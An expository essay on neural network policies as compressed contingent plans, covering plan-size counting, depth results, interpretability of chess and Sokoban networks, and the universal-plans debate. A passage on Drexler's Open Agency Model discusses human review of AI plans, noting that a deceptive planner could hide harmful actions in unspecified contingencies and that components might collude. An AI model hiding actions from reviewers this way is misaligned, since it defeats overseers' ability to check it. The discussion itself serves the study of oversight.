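# Neural network policies as compressed plans: can a plan be both small enough to store and clear enough to review?

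## Conditional plans, policies and the wish to review them

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, a policy is a rule for choosing a machine's next action from its present situation, or from everything its sensors have reported so far. Engineers can write the same policy as a table, a branching plan, a short program, or a neural network, which is a large collection of numbers that a computer has adjusted until the machine behaves well. Each of these, together with the procedure for getting an action from it, is a representation of the policy. Representations differ in compactness, meaning how few bits they take to store, and in legibility, which is roughly how well a person can tell from them what the machine will do. Neural networks are very compact for what they do, but people can hardly read them.

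### States, observations and histories

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, uses the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. A state is a description of the world at one moment, detailed enough that also knowing the past would not improve predictions of the future. The robot's state consists of its location (one of five), the tidiness of the lab (on a five-point scale) and four yes-or-no facts: whether mail is waiting, whether the robot is carrying mail, whether the user wants coffee, and whether the robot has coffee. There are therefore 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states. An action is something the robot can do in one step, such as moving clockwise to the next location or picking up the mail.

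An observation is what the sensors report at a given step, and it may be incomplete or wrong. Outside the mailroom, this robot's mail sensor always reports "no mail". Inside, it misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail that is not there 5% of the time. A history is the record of all observations and actions so far.

If the sensors reveal the exact state at every step, the problem is fully observable, and the policy can ignore the past because the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The policy can then be a lookup table with one entry for each state, which for the robot means 400 entries. If the best action also depends on how much time is left, a 20-step task needs 20 × 400 = 8,000 entries, or about 8 kilobytes at one byte each.

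Under partial observability, the sensors leave some of the state hidden, so the same observation can call for different actions. Suppose the robot has just found the mailbox empty, and mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step (a figure from one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples). One step later, in the hallway, the chance that mail is waiting is 20%. After ten steps away, it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The sensor reports "no mail" both times. Whether it is worth going back depends on how long ago the robot last looked, which only the history contains.

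Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, make the same point with a robot lost in a building full of similar corridors. If the robot acts on its latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same and can get stuck in a loop. Their remedy is a belief state, a probability for each possible state of the world, which the robot updates after every action and observation. The 20% and 89% above are probabilities of this kind. If the robot's model of the world is correct, the belief state preserves everything in the history that bears on the present state, so the robot can discard the history. The policy may still be no smaller, because different histories can lead to different beliefs, and in the worst case the policy must cover as many beliefs as there were histories.

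For this reason the general definition of a policy refers to histories. Boutilier and colleagues define it as a mapping from observable histories to actions, and states take the place of histories only in the fully observable case. The definition has lasted: *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) uses it too, except that each history leads to a set of probabilities over actions, so that the agent may randomise. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of the situation just described.)

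### The size of a plan with every branch written out

A contingent plan specifies an action for every sequence of observations that may arise. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) defines it as a tree in which each node is labeled with an action and each branch with an observation. The agent performs the action at the root, follows the branch that matches what it observes, and repeats this at the next node. For example, a plan for the office robot might start with checking the mailbox. If the sensor detects mail, the robot picks it up and heads for the user's office; if not, it goes to the coffee room. If an agent has no useful sensors, its plan needs no branches and is just a fixed list of actions.

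The tree grows quickly. Take 10 possible observations per step and 20 steps, with the first action coming before any observation. There is one node at the first step, there are 10 at the second and 100 at the third, and so on up to 10^19 at the twentieth. The total is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10^19 = (10^20 − 1) / (10 − 1) ≈ 1.1 × 10^19.

The general formula for the number of nodes, (observations^steps − 1) / (observations − 1), is in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007). At one byte per node, the plan takes up about 11 exabytes, or 11 million one-terabyte drives. A reviewer reading one node per second would need about 350 billion years. If the agent also gets an observation before its first action, as in the model of Boutilier and colleagues, both figures are ten times larger.

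These numbers are for a small problem. A robot that can make only ten different observations per step has very poor sensors, and 20 steps would barely cover a morning of its work. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* calls complete contingent plans "prohibitively large for problems of practical interest" and instead uses online planning, in which the agent plans its next steps as it acts and never builds the whole tree.

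A table with one entry for each history has the same problem. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) point out that such a table can in principle describe any agent. They argue against building one because chess alone would need about 35^100 entries, a number with 155 digits, and neither a designer nor a learning program would ever finish filling them in.

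Their solution uses the example of a pocket calculator. The calculator could store square roots as a table, with a 15-digit answer for every number a user might type, or it could store Newton's method, which fits in a few lines. To find the root of x, the method starts with a guess z and keeps replacing z with z − (z² − x)/(2z) until z² is close enough to x. For x = 2 and a first guess of 1, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. The program gives the same answers as the table and takes almost no space. Pollett (2022), in lecture notes on the same material, describes the key challenge of AI as getting rational behaviour out of "a smallish program rather than a vast table".

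Newton's method is both short and easy to understand. Anyone who knows some calculus can see why it works and predict what it will do with a number that nobody has tried. A neural network is also a short program that replaces a vast table, but it is not easy to understand.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another using many small, similar units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and adds a constant called its bias. The most common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a ReLU with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 outputs 0.5 when its inputs are 1 and 1. When its inputs are 0 and 1, the sum is −1.5, so it outputs 0. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs,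 so a layer of 100 units reading from another layer of 100 has 10,000 weights and 100 biases. Training sets these numbers automatically. It starts from random weights, runs the network on examples or in a simulator, measures how far the result falls short, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the shortfall. The computer repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

A network used as a policy takes the state, or some encoding of the history, as input and outputs a score for each action. The machine takes the action with the highest score. A network with a million four-byte weights occupies 4 megabytes, and the written-out plan above is nearly three trillion times larger. Networks of that size cannot reproduce every plan with 10^19 nodes, but they can approximate some plans closely enough to be useful.

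### Why read a plan before carrying it out

Boutilier and colleagues describe the control engineer's habit of fixing a policy ahead of time, programming it into a device and letting the device run without further deliberation. Anyone who objects to a branch has to do so before the device starts. Testing helps, but it covers only the histories that come up during the test. The robot may work for a month without facing a coffee request, a full mailbox and a faulty sensor at the same time. A reader with the plan on paper could turn to that branch and see what it prescribes. For this robot, the worst outcome is cold coffee, but the same gap in testing matters much more with a chemical plant or a drug trial. Some researchers would close the gap with a machine-checked proof about the plan instead of a human reader.

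In *The Open Agency Model*, a post from early 2023, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes a general scheme for using advanced AI around plans that people can inspect. He wants it to replace the picture of a single agent that has its own goals and makes and carries out its own plans, which stay inside the agent, where people may be unable to interpret them. In an open agency, people give their goals as prompts to several generative models, which return competing proposals. Independent critics compare the proposals. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while monitors check the results and prompt revisions. Drexler notes that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of these roles.

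Plan descriptions in this scheme are external and interpretable, though Drexler's argument that machines can interpret them is stronger than his argument that people can. A plan has to make sense to whatever component carries it out, and it may also make sense to humans, "with caveats". In any case, it isn't a set of Transformer activations (the numbers passing through the kind of network behind current language models). Drexler also suggests that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". This saves reviewers a lot of work, because they can reject an obscure proposal without deciphering it, provided that a clearer one of similar quality is available.

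The follow-up post, *Role Architectures*, has people choose among plans, with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain them. It also says that a system's long-term memory should consist of readable descriptions that people can audit, though this may reduce capability somewhat. In a separate comment, Drexler adds that interpretability matters for the proposals but less for the processes that produce them. By that standard, an unreadable network may write a plan if people can read the plan itself.

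Drexler excludes tasks with fast decision cycles, such as board games and driving, where he thinks a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic. His model fits slower undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug. The exclusion is sensible, since nobody can review a proposal several times a second, but it leaves out some of the best-known uses of neural network policies.

Among the readers who objected to Drexler, one doubted that a readable plan is much of a safeguard. Single agents would presumably output their plans too, and with either design one would still want to examine the activations behind the plan for evidence of deception. The strength of this objection depends on how complete the plan is. If a plan specified an action for every history, and the machines followed it exactly, a patient enough reader would find every harmful action in it, though he might misjudge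 the consequences. But the proposals that people can read are short because they leave most contingencies to the systems that carry out the steps, and a deceptive planner could hide a great deal in what is left unspecified.

Another commenter argues that choosing among proposals conveys too little information about what people want. A useful proposal is at least kilobytes long, but even if people could look through four billion proposals, picking one would convey only 32 bits, or 4 bytes. The model that generated the proposals determines the rest. The commenter suggests showing people two proposals at a time and feeding each choice back, so that four billion proposals would yield two billion bits. This seems right, but it supports gathering more feedback and doesn't address the case for reading plans.

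One reader also thought an agency with people at its decision points would be too slow to stop a hostile AI, and perhaps too slow or expensive to compete in the market. Someone else answered that other models could do the evaluating, at maybe 10 to 20 times the hardware cost, and that humans could not check the plans for some tasks anyway. The instructions for surgery with nanomachines, for example, might run to terabytes. This answer addresses the speed problem by removing human review, which is a serious loss if the appeal was that people could read the plans.

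The remaining worry concerns the system as a whole. One commenter pointed out that corporations made up of decent people can still go astray. Even if every part of a system is readable, someone also has to interpret how the parts combine. By January 2026 Drexler had restated the model in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which answers the related fear that the components will collude. He argues that competitors, critics and monitors have opposed roles, so trust can rest on the structure even when individual parts are unreliable. This is a fair reply to the fear of collusion, but it helps less with failures that involve no collusion, which can also happen in markets and bureaucracies.

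Size is still a problem. An open agency copes with it much as online planning does, by approving a short plan, acting on part of it and revising. Between reviews, what happens depends on policies that the reviewers have not read. To review those as well, they would need either the 11-exabyte written plan, which does not fit in memory, or a network of a million weights, which people cannot read. Is there a representation small enough to store and clear enough to review?

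## How a small network can stand for a very large plan

A network with fixed weights defines a contingent plan, which lists the network's action after every history that could arise. In symbols, if π(h) is the network's action after history h, the plan is the set of pairs (h, π(h)) for every possible h. A machine that followed this plan would behave exactly like one that ran the network. A task with 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps has too many pairs to write down, but anyone with the network can compute any one of them in a fraction of a second.

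The weights have to stay fixed for the network alone to represent the plan. If the machine keeps learning while it operates, its behaviour also depends on the learning rule, so the representation has to include that rule. Although a small network with fixed weights specifies a contingent plan, most contingent plans are too irregular for a small network to reproduce.

### Networks with and without memory

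A feedforward network calculates its output from its current input and stores nothing for the next step. If the input is the latest observation, the network gives the same action at every node that immediately follows that observation, whatever happened earlier. The office robot could not use such a network to decide when to check the mailbox again.

A recurrent network has a memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. At each step it combines the old memory with the new observation, and it gets the action from the result:

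new memory = f(old memory, observation), action = g(new memory).

Here f and g are fixed feedforward networks. We can write out the plan by starting at the root with the initial memory, calculating the new memory for each possible observation, noting the actions, and repeating. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* that engineers commonly use recurrent networks under partial observability because the memory can summarise the history much as a belief state does.

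For the mailbox problem, a single ReLU is enough memory. Let s be 1 when the robot is in the mailroom and 0 otherwise, and update the memory m by

m ← relu(m + 1 − 100s).

In the mailroom the sum is negative, so m becomes 0. Everywhere else m goes up by one per step, so it counts the steps since the robot last looked. If mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, the chance that some is waiting rises above one half at m = 4, where it is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. The rule "go back if m is at least 4" gives the decision at every node of the 20-step tree.

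Some networks output a probability for each action, and the machine picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The equivalent plan has a set of probabilities at each node, and the chance of following a path is the product of the probabilities along it. A network that gives the right move a probability of 80% at each of five turns plays the whole sequence correctly only 33% of the time. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) measured this for a chess network in *Beyond Search-Imitation* by calculating the probability that it would play out an entire forced checkmate. When they trained the network further on games against itself, with nothing to keep its choices varied, the typical probability rose for short checkmates but fell to 7% of its former value for checkmates in five moves. A reviewer who looked only at the most probable move in each position could miss such a change.

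### Forty units and a million cases

The computer scientist Matus Telgarsky found a very simple network that stands for a very long list of cases. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, starts from a function made of two ReLUs:

T(x) = 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − 1/2).

T(x) equals 2x for x between 0 and 1/2, and 2 − 2x for x between 1/2 and 1. It folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its full length. Suppose a robot on a track reads its position as a number x between 0 and 1, applies T to it 20 times in a row, and goes left if the result exceeds 1/2 and right otherwise. From x = 0.3, the successive values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on. The twentieth is 0.8, so the robot goes left. From x = 0.300001, the twentieth value is about 0.15, so the robot goes right.

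The graph of T has a single peak, which crosses the height 1/2 at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4. One application therefore gives three intervals, with the actions right, left and right. Each further application doubles the number of peaks, so after k applications there are 2^(k−1) peaks, 2^k crossings and 2^k + 1 intervals. For k = 20, there are 1,048,577 intervals of constant action. The network has 20 layers of two units, or 40 hidden units, and its 121 weights and biases take up less than 500 bytes. A list of the million actions would take 131 kilobytes at one bit each, not counting the boundaries between intervals. Because every layer does the same thing, a recurrent network could produce the same plan by running one pair of units 20 times.

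The network can be this small only because it has many layers. If all the units were in one layer, each could add only one bend to the graph. A graph with m bends has m + 1 straight pieces, each of which crosses 1/2 at most once, so the robot would need at least 1,048,575 units. Layers help because feeding one function into another can multiply their numbers of pieces, while adding functions together only adds them. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extends this to many other types of network. For every k, he constructs a network with about k³ layers and a few units in each that no network of k layers can closely approximate unless it has exponentially many units. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, compares this to the classical result that shallow logic circuits can need exponentially more parts than deep ones.

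The robot's policy has a simple description despite its million intervals. If x is written in binary, each application of T drops the first digit, and flips all the others if the dropped digit was 1. Except at points exactly on a boundary, the robot therefore goes left whenever the 20th and 21st binary digits of x differ. A person can understand the whole policy from that rule, but could hardly do so from the list of intervals, and would need to do some work to get the rule from the weights. The number of cases in a plan is therefore a poor guide to how hard the plan is to understand.

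The example also depends on carefully chosen weights. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) points out that the oscillations vanish if the triangle is too low. If T is multiplied by a number a no greater than 1/2, 20 applications return a(2a)^19 T(x), a flatter copy of the original triangle. With a = 0.45, the result never exceeds 0.061, so the robot always goes right. The construction proves that a small network can encode a million cases, but training may seldom find weights like these.

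### The same network as a tree

A ReLU network can also be turned into a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs. Each unit is either on, when it passes its sum along, or off, when it outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, only multiplication and addition remain, so each output is a linear formula in the inputs. The tree checks whether each unit's sum is positive, one unit at a time, starting in the first layer. For a first-layer unit, this means comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with a constant. The same is true for later units, because the earlier checks determine which linear formulas describe what the previous layers pass on. Each path ends with linear formulas for the scores of the actions, and a few more comparisons find the highest.

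*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent decision tree, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that builds the tree from the network's weights. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies the idea to control. Each test in the tree splits the space of states along a flat boundary, so every path ends in a region with flat sides. The tree can make machine checking much faster because it relates states to actions more directly than the network does.

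Unfortunately, the tree may be enormous. M units have 2^M combinations of on and off, and Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that M units can indeed encode a tree with 2^M leaves. Many networks do not reach this limit, because no input produces most of the combinations. In the folding network, one unit in each pair is on for every value above 0, which leaves 2^20 combinations instead of 2^40. That is still about a million, and a cleverer tree would not help. Telgarsky proves that a tree with n nodes can divide a line into at most n intervals, so any exact tree for the robot needs at least 1,048,577 nodes. (An approximate tree can be much smaller if the user accepts that it will sometimes act differently.)

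Even in this huge tree, a single position passes through only 21 tests. A reader could easily check what the robot does at x = 0.3 and why, but could not survey everything it might do.

### Stored plans, compressed plans and planners

When people say that a machine "has a plan", they may mean that it has a stored plan, a record of actions worked out beforehand. The machine finds the entry for its situation and carries it out. A compressed plan, such as the folding network, is a shorter representation from which the machine calculates the entry when needed, without predicting what will happen next. A planner, such as a conventional chess program, works out its next steps as it runs by generating possible courses of action, predicting where they lead and picking the best.

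All of these have an equivalent contingent plan, as long as the planner always does the same amount of computation and makes no random choices. They differ in what a reader finds inside. A stored plan contains the actions. A planner written by a programmer contains a goal and a procedure for pursuing it, but the reader has to run it to learn the actions. A compressed plan may show neither the actions nor the goal.

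It is often unclear which of these a trained network is. Its engineers did not program any planning into it, but training may have produced some.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play chess without searching through future moves. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that does search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Producing these 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on one machine. The networks learned to predict the estimates from the position and the move alone. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

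The largest network has 270 million weights, or about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes each. It reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish, with the same time limit as in training, reached 2713. A player rated 200 Elo higher wins about three quarters of the available points. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so the network was not simply looking up stored answers.

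Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues think that overstates the networks' strength, because online ratings for fast games run high and nobody has tested such networks in games at classical time limits. The networks have since improved. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built one with 191 million weights that runs once per position. It scored 2374 in a tournament where the older network scored 2299, and it used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move, though it solved slightly fewer puzzles. Miłosz and colleagues then trained a released network of the same design further on games against itself, which raised its score on another set of puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9% without weakening its play.

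These networks can also play positions unlike any in their training, though less well. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained another network of 270 million weights and found that it consistently made legal moves in very unfamiliar positions. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, it adapted its strategy to some degree but was weaker than programs that search.

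The network of Ruoss and colleagues chooses each move afresh, which causes two faults. Its input includes the current position but almost none of the game so far, so it cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. And when several moves all win, it may begin one winning line, switch to another on the next turn, and fail to win. The researchers had to add a check for repetitions and let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network rated them all above 99%. The network is a contingent plan because it has an action for every position, but it does not always follow one way of winning from move to move.

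Such a network may be a planner as well as a compressed plan, because it could do something like search internally even without a search program around it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that picks moves in Leela Chess Zero, another leading program, without its usual search. They used a probe, a simple function trained to predict a given fact from a network's internal numbers. In positions where the network found a single best line, the probe recovered the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the numbers at the squares involved in those future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and signs that the network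 processes several lines of play, though this varied greatly between positions. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced separate, largely parallel calculations for different candidate moves.

Such calculations do not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined what Leela's network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong, usually because the last layers favoured a safer move. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, and when the researchers pushed the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of them. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed that the network would follow it would have mispredicted thousands of moves.

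Leela's network has some parts of a planner, but it also has habits that can override them. The network of Ruoss and colleagues has a different design and training, so these experiments do not establish how much of this also holds for it.

### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers usually study a recurrent network with a design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It learns from rewards for solving puzzles, without being given a model of the rules to plan with.

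In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. The predictions form routes from boxes to targets, which grow from both ends and change when a problem arises. The routes also become more accurate if the agent must stand still for five steps before acting.

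The researchers tested whether the routes affect behaviour by designing levels with a short and a long way to the solution, then altering the network's memory to favour the long one. When the choice was about the agent's own path, altering the third layer made the network choose the long one 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random alterations of similar size. When it was about a box's path, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%.

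Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, were more cautious. They distinguished having a plan, a sequence of future actions, from searching, which means generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. A probe could predict the box movements of their 1.29-million-weight network up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no record of how good each plan was, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

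In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. Parts of the memory, called path channels, hold one number per square for a direction of movement. A high number means a box or the agent will leave the square in that direction. Some weights extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it, and when two paths compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Clearing the 59 path channels at each step, so they could not carry a plan forward, cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The researchers now liken the numbers in the path channels to estimates of how good each move is. This is close to the search the earlier paper did not find,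 although the network prefers short paths only because they connect first.

So this network is a small planner, and it still has an equivalent contingent plan. That plan has to be indexed by histories, even though the whole board is visible, because a few idle steps can change the network's memory, and it may then act differently on the same board. Anokhin and colleagues found in September 2026 that such networks can spread their planning over several moves. With memory carried from move to move, two to four layers were enough for the best results they observed, while networks without it could still benefit from up to 16. A two-layer network began with a less complete plan than a four-layer one and caught up within a few moves, so its memory at the first move would show only part of what it was going to do. *HRM-Agent* (2025) reports signs of similar behaviour in an agent that finds its way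 through changing mazes and appears to reuse its earlier calculations.

### Is a network really a plan?

One might object that a network is not a plan, because a file of weights contains no explicit goals, reasons or expected outcomes. By contrast, a reader can learn from a factory's plans what the factory is for, why the foundations come first and what should be standing by June.

A network fixes behaviour even if it does not state goals or reasons. Contingent plans in planning theory do not state them either, only actions and observations. Anyone who switches on a machine with a fixed network commits it to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions, in every situation it may meet. The results are the same as if the plan had been written on paper. The chess network also estimates outcomes by outputting a chance of winning for every move, and researchers can read planned routes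 from the Sokoban network's memory.

This reply is correct about behaviour, but the objection still matters for review. A reviewer can notice that a step doesn't serve its purpose, or that circumstances have made it pointless, only if they know the purpose, which a bare list of actions doesn't give. The Sokoban network, for example, often walks in circles at the start of a level, which would look like a mistake in a list of its moves. Taufeeque and colleagues looked inside the network and found that its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. They concluded that the network circles to gain time to work out its route before making a push it cannot undo.

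## Which plans have a short description

Most policies have no short description, because there are far more policies than short bit strings. A policy assigns one of A actions to each of N states, so there are A^N possible policies. A string of b bits has only 2^b possible values, so telling all the policies apart takes log2(A^N) = N log2 A bits, the size of a lookup table. If the office robot chose among four actions, a policy for its 400 states would take 800 bits.

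A better code can be shorter than the table for only a small share of policies. Let n = N log2 A. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1 strings of n − k bits or fewer, and each can stand for at most one policy. There are 2^n policies, so the share that we can shorten by k bits or more is less than 2^(n−k+1) / 2^n = 2^(1−k). We can shorten fewer than one in 500 of the robot's policies by 10 bits or more, and fewer than one in 500,000 by 20 or more. This bound holds for any code, including neural networks, decision trees and computer programs.

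A warehouse with 100 shelves, each either full or empty, has 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible states. Even with only two actions, an arbitrary policy takes about 1.3 × 10^30 bits to store, one for each state, while a one-gigabit memory has less than one bit for every 10^21 states. The share of policies that fit in this memory, written as a decimal, starts with about 4 × 10^29 zeros.

Allowing some mistakes does not shorten the description of most policies much. If a share e of the actions may be wrong, most two-action policies still need about 1 + e log2 e + (1 − e) log2(1 − e) bits per state. For e = 10%, that is 0.53 bits, about half of the one bit per state that the full table needs.

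### Regularities that shorten a policy

The count includes every possible policy, and hardly any of them are useful. A typical one would make the robot do unrelated things in nearly identical situations. A useful policy serves a goal in a world with rules, which tends to make it regular enough to describe briefly.

A plan can have a short description if some variables are irrelevant. If only 10 of the 100 shelves matter, a table needs 2^10 = 1,024 entries, plus about 70 bits to identify the ten. Interchangeable objects also reduce the number of entries. For ten identical crates in ten places, one entry can cover 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements. Many policies are also smooth, meaning that they choose similar actions in nearby states. A heating controller, for example, can use one threshold instead of a separate decision for every tenth of a degree.

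Reusing solutions to repeated subproblems can shorten a plan's description even more. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. The player can move the top 19 to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the 19 on top of it. The same method works for the 19. With one routine for each number of disks and each choice of starting and destination pegs, 120 routines of at most three steps produce the whole plan. *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* relates plans built from such routines to compressed grammars, which shorten a text by naming the passages that recur in it.

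A policy can't be shortened below its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in a given programming language, that produces the right action for every state. Switching to another language changes this length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two. The length of any working program is an upper bound, but no general procedure can find the exact value. The combined length of a network's weights and the code that runs them is therefore an upper bound, and a much shorter program may exist.

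Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A short program containing the rules of chess and an exhaustive search would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the search. A machine that has to act needs a policy that is both short and quick to run.

Poor sensors can rule out a short description even when the goal is simple. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) proves that some partially observable problems have no succinct near-optimal policy, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false. It also proves that nearly succinct policies exist if the observations are informative enough, because old observations soon stop mattering. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) assumes only that, in every state, a guess at the state from the latest observation has some minimum chance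 of being right. If that chance is 50%, the probability of ten wrong guesses in a row is below 0.1%. A compact summary of the history is then enough, even though the machine never learns which guesses were right.

### The universal plans debate

In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether a robot could carry a ready-made reaction to every situation. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, had proposed a planner that receives a goal but no fixed starting state. Because events are unpredictable, the planner prepares a reaction for every situation it anticipates. Schoppers called the result a universal plan and said it "compactly represents every classical plan". In one of his examples, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders around knocking them over.

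Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected with a counting argument about circuits. Suppose a robot's n yes-or-no sensors can give any combination of readings, and the number of yes-or-no outputs controlling its actions is a. There are then (2^a)^(2^n) universal plans. In a circuit of g two-input logic gates, each gate is one of 16 types and each of the 2g + a connections can come from any of g + n places, so there are at most 16^g (g + n)^(2g+a) circuits. To have as many circuits as plans, g must grow exponentially with n. With 100 sensors and one output, g must be about 7 × 10^27.

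Ginsberg accepted that the plans people want might be exceptions, but he thought Schoppers had to show that they were. He gave the example of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for this, but only by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to uncover another. Chess looked harder to cover with a short plan, because a universal plan needs an answer to every reply, however bad. A player who attacks the queen can assume that the opponent will save it, and think again if that doesn't happen. Moving one piece by one square can also change the best move completely, so assuming that similar positions have similar best moves does little to shorten the plan.

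He did not object to planning for all reasonably likely contingencies, and he thought approximate universal plans could handle walking or video games. He wanted planning at run time for tasks where more thought should lead to better choices.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count applies to arbitrary functions. The same reasoning would imply that vision is impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. He then wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! (about 10^56) ways. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, using a visual system and a circuit of 152 gates.

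The visual system has a handful of markers that point to places in the image. One marker points to the block to copy next. Blockhead finds another block with the same letter, moves a second marker to the top of whatever is piled on it, and clears the pile onto the table one block at a time. It then adds the matching block to the new stack and moves the first marker up to the next letter. It doesn't matter which blocks were in the pile, so a huge number of arrangements lead to the same actions. The markers also serve as memory, which universal plans in Ginsberg's sense lack.

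The figure of 152 gates somewhat understates the computation needed, because the visual system does much of it and Chapman let that system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Still, apart from recognising letters, the visual system's operations are general, such as finding an object or moving a marker upward. Chapman had not built the answer into the sensors, which is what Ginsberg thought Nilsson had done.

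Schoppers (1989, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*) defended universal plans as caches, or stores of reactions worked out in advance for whole classes of situations. They use more memory but save time when the robot has to act. Schoppers (1994, *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*) added that Ginsberg's estimate wrongly treats the sensor readings as independent. With N blocks there are about N^N states, but the universal plans grow only in proportion to N³. Doubling the number of blocks from 9 to 18 raises the number of states from about 4 × 10^8 to 4 × 10^22, but makes the plan only about eight times longer. The plans stay small because their rules use variables, so a rule such as "if something is on top of x, move it to the table" works for any block x.

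Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, noted that by then the two sides seemed to agree on a distinction between plans that give an action in every situation and plans that cover only some situations, mainly to store the results of earlier planning.

A decade later, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) found that the debate had not settled the question rigorously. They proved that some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, fast and complete, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. A plan is small and fast if its memory and its time per decision grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and complete if it reaches the goal whenever this is possible.

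The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part conditions. For each number of variables, Jonsson and colleagues construct one planning domain whose starting states encode all the 3-SAT problems of that size. A small, fast and complete plan for the domain would solve all of them quickly. Completeness is easy to combine with either speed or small size. A gigantic decision tree is fast and complete, and a planner that searches afresh at every step is small and complete. Trained networks are usually small and fast but incomplete.

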